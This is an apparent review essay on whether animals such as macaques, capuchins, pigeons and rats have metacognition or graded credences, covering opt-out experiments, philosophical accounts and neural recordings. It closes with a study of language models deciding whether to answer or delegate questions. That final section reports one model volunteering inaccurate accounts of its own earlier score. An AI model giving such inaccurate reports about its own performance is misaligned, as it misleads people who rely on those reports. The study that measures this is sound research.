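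Experiments on monkeys' brains avoid that problem by having the animal answer and then judge its answer on the same trial. According to Subias and colleagues, temporarily inactivating certain frontal regions impaired monkeys' judgments about their memory without impairing the memory itself. Disrupting part of the lateral prefrontal cortex likewise impaired their confidence judgments about perception but not the perception itself. I find these results more persuasive than the memory-load results because the trial is equally difficult for both responses. They show that judging confidence depends on something the first answer doesn't need. A skeptic can still say that the disrupted regions are where the monkey links a weak memory to a low bet, a link it learned from rewards.

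### Capuchins and the middle response

The comparison between "middle" and opting out came from work with capuchins, monkeys that do well on many tests of learning. In 2009 Beran and colleagues gave six of them two versions of the sparse-dense task, both with a third response for boxes of middling density. In one version this response earned food, and in the other it cancelled the trial and earned nothing.

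The capuchins learned to use "middle" but hardly ever opted out. In a second experiment, the researchers matched the overall pace of the two tasks, and five of the six monkeys showed the same difference. Even when errors led to 90-second timeouts, the capuchins rarely opted out.

The capuchins' use of "middle" shows that they could recognize middling boxes and attach a response to them. This rules out poor eyesight or confusion about the third icon as an explanation. Subias and colleagues also think that macaques, which do opt out of such boxes, are unlikely to be treating the opt-out as one more category, because capuchins did not use it that way.

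That inference is weak. "Middle" earned pellets and opting out did not, so an animal that learns from food should learn "middle" more readily. The capuchins did, which fits the associative explanation quite well. The macaques' willingness to make a response that earns nothing does need explaining, but they might still treat opting out as a response to a category of boxes and have a stronger reason to use it, such as a greater dislike of timeouts.

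### Do capuchins simply like to gamble?

An animal may guess even when it can tell that it is uncertain. Subias and colleagues note that capuchins tolerate a good deal of risk, and that the usual tests may therefore underestimate their ability to monitor uncertainty.

The earlier formula for unrewarded opt-outs makes this suggestion more exact. It puts the threshold for answering at *T* / (1 + *T*), where *T* is the size of the timeout penalty relative to the value of a correct answer. A monkey with a *T* of 0.5 should answer whenever its chance of being correct is above one third. If there are only two answers, a blind guess succeeds half the time, so the monkey should never opt out. Even if it knew its own uncertainty perfectly, its opt-out behavior would not show it. With six answers, a blind guess succeeds only one time in six, so the same monkey should opt out when it can only guess.

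Beran and colleagues later used a task with six choices, and most of the capuchins sometimes opted out. In another study, described by Subias and colleagues, capuchins opted out more on trials with a lower chance of success after the experimenters changed the rewards, though still fairly rarely. The risk explanation predicts both results, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that capuchins have no usable information about their chances. But that information need not be about themselves, since a monkey could learn that answering on a certain kind of display is seldom rewarded when there are six answers to choose from.

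A taste for risk is harder to accept as an explanation for guessing when the timeouts are long. Suppose each trial takes five seconds, and the monkey has an even chance of being right on a quarter of the trials and gets all the others right. If it never opts out, it earns about 3.2 pellets a minute, because it spends most of the session waiting. If it declines the trials on which it would be guessing, it earns 9. A capuchin that keeps guessing loses almost two thirds of its food, so it would have to enjoy gambling very much for that to explain its behavior. More likely, it does not connect the long wait with the guess that caused it, or it finds it hard not to choose an answer that might bring food. Either explanation would leave open whether it knows it is guessing.

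A different method gets around the reluctance to opt out. The animal takes a memory test in one place and collects any food in another, and it has to set off before it learns whether it was right. Chimpanzees, which lost the food if they arrived late, left for the dispenser more often after correct answers than after errors. Capuchins' movements in a similar test also tracked their accuracy, though less precisely. This method lets capuchins express confidence by going to get food, which they are eager to do. The results suggest that at least some capuchins have a signal of their own accuracy that they seldom express by opting out, though the cue might have been the speed of their own answers.

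### Pigeons

Pigeons learn associations very well but have done badly on tests of metacognition. Inman and Shettleworth (1999) and Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) gave them memory tests they could decline. Smith and colleagues point out that both studies rewarded declining directly with food, which gave the pigeons a reason to decline that the capuchins in the density task lacked. As described earlier, the pigeons declined more often after long waits but were no more accurate on the tests they chose to take. Sutton and Shettleworth concluded that pigeons do not show metamemory, the monitoring of one's own memory, although they considered it clearly established in macaques.

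Smith and colleagues used the uneven pattern of results across species to argue against associative explanations. All these animals share the basic capacity to learn from reward, they reasoned, so if that capacity were enough to produce the macaques' results, the other species should produce them too.

The argument works against the simplest associative explanation, on which any animal with a history of rewards will learn to decline the right trials. It is weaker against explanations that rely on a particular cue. A person can't be trained to respond to an ultrasonic whistle, because people can't hear it, but this doesn't show that a dog learns to respond to the whistle by something other than association. Similarly, pigeons may fail because the strength of a memory is not available to them as a cue, or because the length of the wait is a stronger cue. If memory strength is available to macaques,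 they could have learned to use it by ordinary association.

Macaques can use some information about the state of a particular memory, and the pigeons' failure suggests that pigeons cannot. This difference is a finding about metacognition on the procedural conception, and it agrees with Hampton's evidence for a private signal. It does not explain how macaques learned to use the signal.

The samples are also small for working out which species have the ability. Three of Foote and Crystal's eight rats declined tests selectively. If three eighths of all rats would do so, an experimenter who tested only two would miss the ability 39 percent of the time, and one who tested four would miss it 15 percent of the time. Subias and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which two capuchins both declined more tests after longer delays, but only one was more accurate on the tests it chose. Hampton's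 two macaques showed the same pattern, yet researchers usually count the macaque experiment as a success for the species and the capuchin experiment as inconclusive. Later work on macaques partly justifies this, but the original data look similar.

### Where the primates stand

Subias and colleagues sorted the tested primates by the strength of the evidence. "High" means success on several kinds of test with suitable controls. "Moderate" means mixed results or success on only one kind of test.

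| Primates | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas, rhesus macaques | high |
| Bonobos, Japanese macaques, lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons | moderate |
| Tufted capuchins | moderate |
| Three species of lemur | low |

They report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and describe the question as unresolved for capuchins. Researchers still disagree about whether to call those processes metacognition.

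Japanese macaques and capuchins both have the middle rating, but for different reasons. Researchers have tested Japanese macaques only on looking into tubes for food, which they did well. Capuchins have taken many kinds of test, with conflicting results. In the tube task, some capuchins looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent tubes that could not show them anything. When the experimenters made looking harder, capuchins looked less whether or not they knew where the food was. Apes and Japanese macaques mainly cut out unnecessary looks, which suggests that they were weighing the effort against what they already knew. But capuchins did better when there were fewer places to search, so some of their failures may have come from an overloaded memory.

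Some top-rated animals have also failed tests. Orangutans and gorillas could either search for two grapes under one of several cups or take a single grape from a safe cup. They tended to take the safe grape when they lacked the information to find the pair. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. Rhesus macaques have passed this version, which rules out response competition. If the pigeons' failure reflects a limit in their abilities, the apes' failure may too. Another plausible explanation is that apes usually get much less training, which would also apply to some other species.

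### When is it worth knowing that one is uncertain?

Information about its chances of success is useful to an animal only if it could change the animal's choice. This makes Watson's evolutionary simulation relevant to the differences between species. In the simulation, a trait for judging one's chances spread mainly where difficulty varied or where hard tasks brought large rewards.

For example, suppose declining a trial earns 1, and an attempt has a 90 percent chance of success on half of the trials and a 10 percent chance on the other half. The table gives the average earnings for three different rewards for success.

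| Reward for success | Always decline | Always attempt | Attempt only the easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Telling easy occasions from hard ones helps only in the middle row. When success is worth little, the animal should always decline, and when it is worth a great deal, the animal should always try. If every occasion had a 50 percent chance of success, there would be no difference to detect, so the ability would not help in any row. High rewards favored the trait on hard tasks because an animal would lose a lot by declining everything and, given the difficulty, would also lose a lot by attempting everything.

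An opt-out experiment therefore tests for metacognition only if its payoffs put the animal in roughly the middle row. The same boxes and timeouts may do this for a macaque that hates waiting but not for a capuchin that hardly minds. The same issue arises over evolutionary time. Subias and colleagues mention a proposal that metacognition evolves in species whose food and social life fluctuate, which agrees with the simulation's result about variable difficulty. Too few species have taken the same test to check this proposal.

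An experimenter could separate motive from ability by first measuring each animal's tolerance for risk. Before the density task, the animal would choose between opting out and picking a colored card that it had learned was correct half the time, with the usual pellet or timeout as the outcome. The experimenter would lengthen the timeout until the animal reliably opted out. If a capuchin then declined the card but kept answering density trials on which it was right only half the time, its tolerance for risk could not explain the difference. If it began to decline those trials too, the gap between capuchins and macaques would look more like a difference in temperament.

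## Could an animal without metacognition still have graded credences?

Even a capuchin that tolerates risk needs some way to register that one guess is riskier than another. Beliefs of different strengths would let it do this without metacognition, so monkeys could have credences even if they don't monitor their own minds. Peter Carruthers denies that opting out shows metacognition, but his own explanation of it depends on monkeys having credences.

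### Beliefs and desires of different strengths

Carruthers set out that explanation in 2008. He credited animals only with first-order beliefs and desires, but assumed that both come in degrees. Suppose Murph, the macaque from the sparse-dense task, sees a box near the boundary and believes slightly more strongly that it is dense than that it is sparse. He wants a pellet and no timeout. These states give him two almost equally strong plans, to answer "dense" and to answer "sparse". If the stronger plan always won, he would answer "dense" and never opt out. Carruthers therefore added a gatekeeping mechanism, which holds the animal back when two conflicting plans are too close in strength and makes it look for more information. The conflict may also make the animal anxious or hesitant, as Natua seemed to be near his threshold.

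Critics replied that such a gatekeeper already counts as metacognition because it assesses whether first-order cognition is likely to produce a correct response. This overstates the gatekeeper's task, which is only to detect that two plans are about equally strong. A kitchen balance likewise settles near the middle without assessing its own accuracy. But the critics had noticed a real gap, because Carruthers had to add something to regulate beliefs and desires before they could explain opting out.

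In 2012, Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie appealed instead to how people ordinarily make decisions. As Carruthers later summarized their account, the animal rehearses an action in working memory, such as pressing the "dense" key, and uses what it knows about the task to appraise how likely the action is to succeed. If success looks unlikely, the imagined action produces a bad feeling, and the animal turns to an option that feels better.

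Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to Murph, a timeout −2 and opting out 0. If he is 95 percent confident that a box is dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.85 on average. If he is only 55 percent confident, it is worth −0.35, and opting out feels better. His bad feeling is about pressing the key. To choose this way, he needs a credence about the box and some knowledge of the payoffs, but he doesn't need to think about that credence.

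### Why Carruthers also rejects simple conditioning

An associative theorist could accept most of this account but replace the rehearsal with a stored habit. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, reject the habit version. They accept that monkeys and many other animals make flexible decisions under executive control, and base their own explanation on research into how people imagine and evaluate future outcomes.

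Carruthers's case against conditioning relies partly on the memory experiments. To make a good choice before a test appears, a monkey must either keep an image of the picture in working memory or retrieve one from long-term memory. Both require the animal to direct its attention, and primates share most of the mechanisms for doing so.

He also cites the finding that macaques opted out less under a memory load, which the response-strength model could fit but not explain. Rehearsal could explain it, because if a monkey opts out after imagining how its answers would turn out, a load on working memory should interfere with opting out in particular.

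These arguments support deliberation more than credence. A monkey could imagine pressing "dense" and feel bad because pressing that key after similar impressions has often earned no reward. It would then be deliberating with remembered rewards, and might have no degree of belief about the box.

### Monitoring without a concept of mind

Carruthers distinguished two senses of metacognition, and he and Williams accept only the one that requires an animal to represent its own mental processes. Attention controls perception, and part of the attentional system constantly checks unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, but nobody calls this metacognitive, because the system responds to what the sights and memories are about. An animal would not need a concept of doubt to represent its own mental state, just as a person who thinks "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest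 can represent a bear without recognizing it as one. But Carruthers and Williams see no need for any such representation to explain how animals behave in an opt-out experiment.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a broader definition of metacognition in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), which includes any ability that lets an individual monitor and control its own cognitive activity. On her account, a search of memory has features such as how soon an answer begins to form and how many alternatives come up with it. The brain learns, without conscious selection, which of these features have accompanied success in the past, and uses them to produce a feeling of confidence or doubt that guides the next decision. The feeling depends on how the processing is going rather than on what the memory is about, and an animal can have it without a concept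 of memory.

Proust treats this process as compatible with learning from reinforcement. She distinguishes external feedback, such as a food pellet, from internal feedback, which comes from the activity itself. An animal could compare its present confidence with a running average of past outcomes at similar levels of confidence, and correct its standards when the two differ. This fits Hampton's observation that animals can form associations with a private signal. It also means that evidence that a monkey learned when to opt out would not refute Proust.

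Carruthers objects that such a broad definition trivializes metacognition, because the brain predicts and corrects its own processing everywhere. The metacognition entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives keeping one's balance as an example of what the definition seems to include. Proust answers that metacognition is the whole animal's control over activities aimed at information, and that it works through conscious feelings the animal can follow or ignore. This excludes balance, but it also makes the classification depend on conscious feelings, which an opt-out curve cannot reveal. Proust's arguments for these feelings draw on brain anatomy and evolution, and are much less direct than the behavioral evidence.

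#### A dissociation that both sides predicted

Carruthers predicted in 2014 that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still opt out adaptively but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, tested this in 2019 on matched groups of autistic and neurotypical adults. Each person did an opt-out task modeled on those used with monkeys and a task in which they explicitly judged their confidence.

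According to Carruthers and Williams, autistic adults did as well as the comparison group at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The ability to understand other people's minds accounted for some of the differences in explicit confidence but was unrelated to opting out.

Proust reports a similar split in young children. Three-year-olds in a study by Bernard and colleagues skipped hard trials adaptively, and their success was unrelated to their understanding of false beliefs. In a study by Paulus and colleagues, children looked longer at faces expressing high confidence when they had remembered correctly, but their explicit ratings did not distinguish what they remembered from what they had forgotten.

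Proust and Carruthers both expect such splits, Proust because she separates procedural from declarative metacognition, and Carruthers because he thinks opting out is not metacognitive at all. The results therefore count against a single capacity behind both tasks but do little to decide between Proust and Carruthers. Carruthers and Williams admit that two separate capacities could explain their data, but see little remaining reason to believe in the second. They do fairly object to an older argument that uses what people say about their doubts as evidence of why people, or monkeys, opt out. Such reports are poor evidence if opting out and reporting doubt are so loosely connected in people.

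#### What does Hampton's task require?

The same disagreement arises over Hampton's experiment, where monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before seeing it. Shea and Heyes credit the successful macaque with metamemory, but Carruthers and Williams think it needed only a memory. They argue that having a memory simply amounts to acting differently than one would without it.

Their description works well once the test has appeared, when the monkey can pick the picture it remembers. It is less complete for the earlier choice of whether to take the test. Carruthers suggests the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever the memory image shows. A monkey that has forgotten the picture has no image to supply X, so it must respond to the absence of an image. It must also respond differently to faint and vivid images.

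A monkey could still decide whether to take a memory test using a first-order credence. It might be 90 percent confident after seeing one picture, and 30 percent confident after seeing another, that taking the test will bring the preferred food. That belief is about food, even though its strength depends on the state of the monkey's memory. Shea and Heyes count this use of memory as metamemory, but Carruthers doesn't, because the belief does not represent the memory.

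Goupil and Kouider had infants of 12 and 18 months point to the box where they thought a toy was, then measured how long the infants searched for it. Search time depended on both the delay and whether the infant had pointed to the right box. Memory strength could explain both effects, although Proust thinks the study counts against this explanation because memory strength would predict an effect of delay alone. Memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and stronger ones should produce both more correct pointing and longer searches. The study is therefore good evidence that infants have a graded state related to accuracy, but weak evidence that they monitor it.

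The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2019, Proust wrote that Carruthers's "questioning" emotions, such as curiosity, and the metacognitive feelings she describes might differ largely in terminology. In 2022, Carruthers and Williams accepted a limited, "model-free" form of metacognition in animals, in which the animal represents one of its mental states or processes without even a simple model of its own mind.

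They defended two examples. The first is that curiosity and the signals from a failed memory search involve a representation with the content "unknown". The second is that an animal deciding whether to make a mental effort appraises a signal of how heavily the task engages its executive resources. The first example could apply to a monkey that searches its memory for Hampton's picture and finds nothing, which is a change from the 2019 position. It doesn't support a metacognitive reading of the sparse-dense task, because there the monkey is looking at the box, not searching its memory.

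### What kind of quantity is P(long | *x*)?

In the payoff model of Jozefowiez and colleagues, the probability that a noise was long given the rat's impression of it, P(long | *x*), looks like a credence. A real rat that chose in the same way might have a graded belief that the noise was long, or it might have stored only the average number of pellets that each lever has earned after such impressions. In the original experiment, the chance of being right and the average reward are always proportional because a correct answer always earns six pellets, so an 80 percent chance of being right means an average of 4.8 pellets.

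Alternatively, a modeler could describe an animal's choices with probabilities even if no state of the animal corresponded to them. The monkey in the deferred-feedback experiment, for example, could have produced its smooth hump of opt-outs from reactions that spread from the easiest boxes to the harder ones.

A Bayesian model can fit an animal's behavior well even if the animal has no graded credences. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) modeled monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and could then take a safe bet. The model updates its belief about the direction as evidence comes in. It accounted for the monkeys' accuracy and predicted their confidence, including where the two diverged. A single model that covers both is more impressive than a separate curve for each, but it would take further evidence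 to show that the monkeys themselves have such beliefs.

Credences can also be inaccurate. The monkey that misplaced the boundary between sparse and dense may have had confident false beliefs about the boxes in bin 13. A graded confidence signal might also track something other than the probability of being right. The OECS entry describes evidence that human confidence follows self-consistency, or how reliably a person would give the same answer again. Such a signal would be about the stability of the person's own judgments, so it might be closer to metacognition than to a credence about the world.

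A credence can guide a wider range of actions than a reward estimate can. A belief that the noise was long can guide any action that depends on the noise's length, whatever the animal currently wants. A stored average of the pellets earned by pressing a lever applies only to that lever, and only while the payoffs stay the same. Experimenters can test for this difference by changing one part of the situation and keeping the rest the same.

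### Change the payoff and keep the evidence

Suppose the long lever begins to give 12 pellets and the short lever still gives six. The experimenters teach the rat about the change using only eight-second noises, which are easy. They then play harder noises, give no feedback, and make the rat answer. The table shows what the rat should do if it values each lever by its average number of pellets.

| Chance that the noise was long | Value of short lever | Value of long lever, from a credence | Value of long lever, from stored averages | Choice, credence / stored averages |
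|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 | long / long |
| 60% | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 | long / long |
| 40% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | long / short |
| 5% | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | short / short |

A rat with a credence can multiply it by the new payoff immediately. This would double the value of the long lever at every duration, so the rat's answers would change for noises that were probably short. A rat with stored averages has updated them only for impressions like those of an eight-second noise. The increase might spread to similar noises through generalization, but it should then fade with distance from eight seconds.

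Changing the reward for opting out would be a much weaker test. That reward is the same after every noise, so a rat with stored averages would have to relearn only one number, and could adjust its choices for every noise after a few trials.

Zakrzewski and colleagues came close to the better test in 2014. Their monkeys classified boxes as sparse or dense, earning on-screen tokens for correct answers and losing them all after an error. Before answering, a monkey could "cash out" to secure its tokens, but this led to a timeout, and the monkey still had to classify the box. According to Proust, the monkeys cashed out mostly when they were uncertain, and their decisions combined the difficulty of the box with the number of tokens at risk.

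The best policy follows from a short calculation. Let the monkey have *n* tokens and a probability *p* of answering correctly, and let the timeout cost it as much as losing *k* tokens. If it answers without cashing out, it can expect *p*(*n* + 1) tokens. If it cashes out first, it can expect *n* − *k* + *p*. Cashing out is better when

*n*(1 − *p*) > *k*

With *k* equal to one token, a monkey holding two tokens should cash out only if its chance of error is above 50 percent, which never happens when there are two answers. With ten tokens, it should cash out if its chance of error is above 10 percent. The right decision for the same box therefore changes as the tokens accumulate.

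A monkey with a credence could work this out from the stakes, but with enough practice a monkey could instead learn a separate reward average for each combination of density and tokens. The finding that macaques take account of both density and tokens counts against any explanation from density alone. To rule out learned averages, the experimenters would have to give the monkeys a larger stake than they had ever held and look at their first few decisions.

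### Change the evidence and keep the payoff

A credence should also change when an animal gets more evidence while the rewards stay the same. In an experiment by Yang and Shadlen (2007), monkeys learned to combine probabilistic information from several shapes. Neurons in their parietal cortex added and subtracted the shapes' contributions.

Probability theory prescribes just this kind of addition. Suppose one shape makes it four times as likely that the left target will pay as the right, and a second, independent shape makes it 1.5 times as likely. The odds multiply to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent, and on a logarithmic scale multiplying becomes adding:

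log 4 + log 1.5 = log 6

An animal that averaged its reward rates for the two shapes, 80 and 60 percent, would expect 70 percent, so a second encouraging shape would make it less confident. Neurons that add evidence count against averaging but not against associative learning in general, because standard associative models also add the strengths of cues that appear together. The monkeys had learned the shapes' weights from rewards, and an animal could use such weights as evidence about the targets or be drawn directly to the targets by them.

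### Use the estimate for a new purpose

Most transfer experiments changed the stimuli but not what the animal used the opt-out response for. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, the monkeys made new kinds of judgments but always used that response to escape hard trials. To look for a credence, an experimenter would keep the stimuli and change what the animal can do with its estimate.

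Shea and Heyes proposed a test for consciousness that uses a similar criterion, whether a memory trace informs a range of behaviors. Someone who doubts the link to consciousness can still use the criterion, because philosophers usually take a belief to be a state that informs many different actions.

For example, a rat could learn to judge noises to earn pellets and, in a separate task, learn that water comes from the left spout after a long noise and the right spout after a short one. The experimenters would then add a background hum to the pellet task only, making the noises harder to judge, until the rat often declined them. Finally, they would play the hum in the water task. If the hum has weakened the rat's beliefs about the noises, the rat should give up sooner at its chosen spout. If the rat has only learned which levers earn pellets during a hum, the hum should not change how long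 it waits for water.

The hum might also have become unpleasant because the rat associates it with lost pellets. Researchers could check for this by including a few trials in which a light shows the correct spout, so that the rat does not have to judge the noise. If the rat gave up early only when it had to rely on the noise, its behavior would be hard to explain without something like a credence.

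### Does one signal in the brain carry choice, confidence and opting out?

Recordings from neurons bear on whether these probabilities are more than a modeler's description. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and his colleagues published an experiment in which rats smelled a mixture of odors and chose a side according to which odor was stronger. According to Proust's description of the design, the reward for a correct choice came only after several seconds. While waiting, a rat could give up and start a new trial by returning to the port where it had sampled the odor, so the time it was willing to wait indicated its confidence.

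The rats gave up adaptively on uncertain trials. The same mixture could lead to a confident correct choice on one trial and a doubtful error on another. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, predicted whether the choice would prove correct.

A simple calculation shows why a rat's confidence should differ between errors and correct choices. Suppose the rat's impression of each mixture falls on a scale with the boundary at 0, and scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The rat's confidence depends on how far the impression lies from the boundary.

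| True distance of the mixture from the boundary | Correct | Average distance of the impression when correct | Average distance of the impression when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The rat misjudges an easy mixture only when its impression falls just across the boundary, so its confidence should be lowest on these rare errors.

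Proust concludes that reinforcement of stimuli cannot explain the rats' behavior. This is correct if the stimulus is the mixture in the experimenters' bottle, but not if the rat learns from its impressions, as the payoff model assumes. Impressions just across the boundary have been rewarded less often, whatever mixture produced them, so a rat that stored average rewards would also wait less after its errors.

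She adds that the neurons followed accuracy rather than predicted reward, and the OECS entry reports that their activity was unrelated to recent reward history. The neurons were therefore not simply reacting to a run of good or bad luck. But the rats had learned the task over a long period and were rewarded only for correct choices, so the chance of being correct and the average reward after a given impression would still rise and fall together.

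#### Moving dots and a safe bet

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) reported on rhesus monkeys that watched a field of moving dots and indicated its direction by looking at one of two targets. On some trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. A correct answer earned a reward, an error led to a timeout, and the third target gave a smaller but certain reward (*Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task*).

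The monkeys took the safe reward most often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. Because the safe reward was offered only on some trials, and only after the motion, a monkey could not simply plan to opt out while it watched.

The researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps to direct the eyes. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a 2012 review, explains that neurons there fire increasingly fast as evidence builds up for the target they represent, while neurons for the other target fire less. When the monkey took the safe reward, a typical neuron's activity lay between its levels for the two directions. A single quantity, the neuron's level of activity, was therefore related to both which answer the monkey gave and whether it answered at all.

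In a University of Washington news release, the researchers said that even a yes-or-no choice leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief". They thought the parietal cortex probably passes this quantity to areas that anticipate reward, which then influence whether the monkey takes the safe option. This would closely match Carruthers's account, since one part of the brain would hold something like a credence about the dots and another would combine it with the payoffs. If frontal areas help to read out the quantity, this would also explain how disrupting them can impair monkeys' confidence without impairing their answers.

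Recordings alone show only a correlation. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports an experiment that used light to silence small groups of neurons in an area that responds to visual motion, while two monkeys did a similar task. This biased both the monkeys' judgments of direction and their use of the safe bet, but the effects were temporary. The evidence reaching the monkeys' decisions changed while the payoffs stayed the same, and choice and confidence changed together. This is good evidence that choice and confidence share a source, but it is also what one would expect if the monkeys were estimating rewards from the same disturbed impression of the motion.

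A computer model shows that the neural pattern is weak evidence for whether a system represents belief or expected reward. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) describes an artificial neural network that learned from rewards alone to judge visual stimuli and to opt out for a small, certain reward. The network came to represent its decisions and its confidence with one common variable, much as the parietal neurons do. A system can therefore acquire this code through reward learning, but the code may still represent probabilities, since a system might learn to track them because doing so earns more reward.

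Confidence may also depend on the activity of many neurons and on elapsed time, rather than on a single variable. In a common model of decisions, evidence for each answer accumulates until one total reaches a threshold. If the winning total always stopped at the same level, that level could not distinguish a well-founded choice from a lucky one. However, *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports that parietal neurons representing the chosen target carried information about accuracy shortly before the monkey reported its choice. The paper also shows that this information would produce the patterns of confidence seen in people. Time may matter because the same amount of evidence can be less trustworthy when it took longer to accumulate.

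These studies make it unlikely that graded probabilities exist only in the equations, at least for macaques judging motion. An experimenter could test whether the neurons carry credences or expected rewards by repeating the recordings with a colored border that shows the monkey, before each trial, whether a correct answer will earn one drop of juice or two. When the motion is equally clear, neurons that carry a credence about the dots should respond the same way under both colors, while neurons that carry expected reward should respond differently, and the monkey's use of the safe option should change with those responses.

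## What have opt-out tests of language models found?

A monkey can't report its confidence, so researchers infer it from the monkey's lever responses, bets and neural activity. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes so many people's accounts of being unsure that a model can produce a fluent account of its own, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt. Some researchers have therefore ignored what models say about themselves and given them a way to decline hard questions.

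### Answer the question or pass it on

Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, released in September 2025 and accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, used an opt-out test called the Delegate Game. A model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model first reads a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows the teammate's results but not which of the model's own answers were right. It can use the record to estimate how good the teammate is, but not to learn which questions it tends to get wrong itself.

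Before the game, Ackerman had each model answer all the questions without a teammate. These baseline answers serve the same purpose as an animal's forced trials.

The questions came from two public sets. GPQA has 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, and Ackerman drew 500 short-answer questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA. Because the sets differ in both subject and format, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the GPQA questions and a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA questions. At baseline, the models correctly answered 30 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 9 to 42 percent of the short-answer questions, so every model had many questions worth skipping.

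| Developer | Models in the Delegate Game, with release dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024), Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (July 2025) |
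| Others | DeepSeek Chat V3 (December 2024), Grok 3 (February 2025), Qwen 3 (July 2025) |

### Removing the obvious cues

A model might pass on a question only because it looks like the kind people find hard, which is the equivalent of stimulus avoidance in animals. The monkey experiments controlled for this by using the same pictures on easy and hard trials. That control doesn't work for factual questions, because each one is about equally hard every time it appears. Ackerman instead measured the features that make a question look hard and removed their influence statistically.

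The features included the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, along with human difficulty ratings where the question set had them. For models whose probabilities for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) are available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

The statistical tool was partial correlation. Let *x* be whether the model was right at baseline, *y* whether it chooses to answer in the game, and *z* how hard the question looks. The correlation between *x* and *y* that remains after allowing for *z* is

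(r*xy* − r*xz* × r*yz*) / √((1 − r*xz*²)(1 − r*yz*²))

Suppose a model is right less often on questions that look hard (r*xz* = −0.4) and chooses to answer them less often (r*yz* = −0.5). If its choices depended only on how hard questions looked, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer would be 0.20, and the formula would reduce it to zero. If the observed correlation were 0.35, the formula would leave about 0.19 to be explained by something other than apparent difficulty. The formula can only remove the effects of measured features, though, and Ackerman acknowledges that others may remain.

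### What the models did

Many models tended to choose to answer the questions they had got right at baseline, but not reliably. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was about 0.3, and few models showed this tendency on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a blunt measure of confidence, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer or guess a right one. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which measures how evenly it spread its probability over the options:

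*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Entropy is about 0.24 bits when a model gives one option 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each, and 2 bits when it gives all four options 25 percent. For the models whose probabilities are available, entropy predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best case. So some models' choices to delegate depend on something related to how strongly they favored one answer, though even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in those choices unexplained.

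Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did. Nearly 30 percent of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so in those cases models were more likely to delegate the kinds of questions they were good at. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

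Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. An invented example shows how demanding this standard is. In each row, the model passes on half the questions.

| Correlation between being right and answering | Model alone | Teammate alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
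| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 57% |

In the last row, the model has useful information about itself, but its team still scores less than the model would alone because the model delegates too often to a weak partner. Ackerman found that OpenAI's models almost always leaned toward answering. An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes the opposite bias in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which delegated too much. Similarly, capuchins' preference for risk may hide what they know about their chances of success.

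Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked, and the explanations were unreliable. One gave its score on the earlier questions as 22 percent and another gave it as 64 percent, though the record did not include its score. This supports Ackerman's decision to study models' behavior instead of their self-reports.

Including a teammate in the Delegate Game also seems to have been useful. In a simpler game, models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and got nothing for passing. Their choices in that game were more closely related to their estimates of how hard people would find the question than their choices in the Delegate Game were.

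### Deciding before answering

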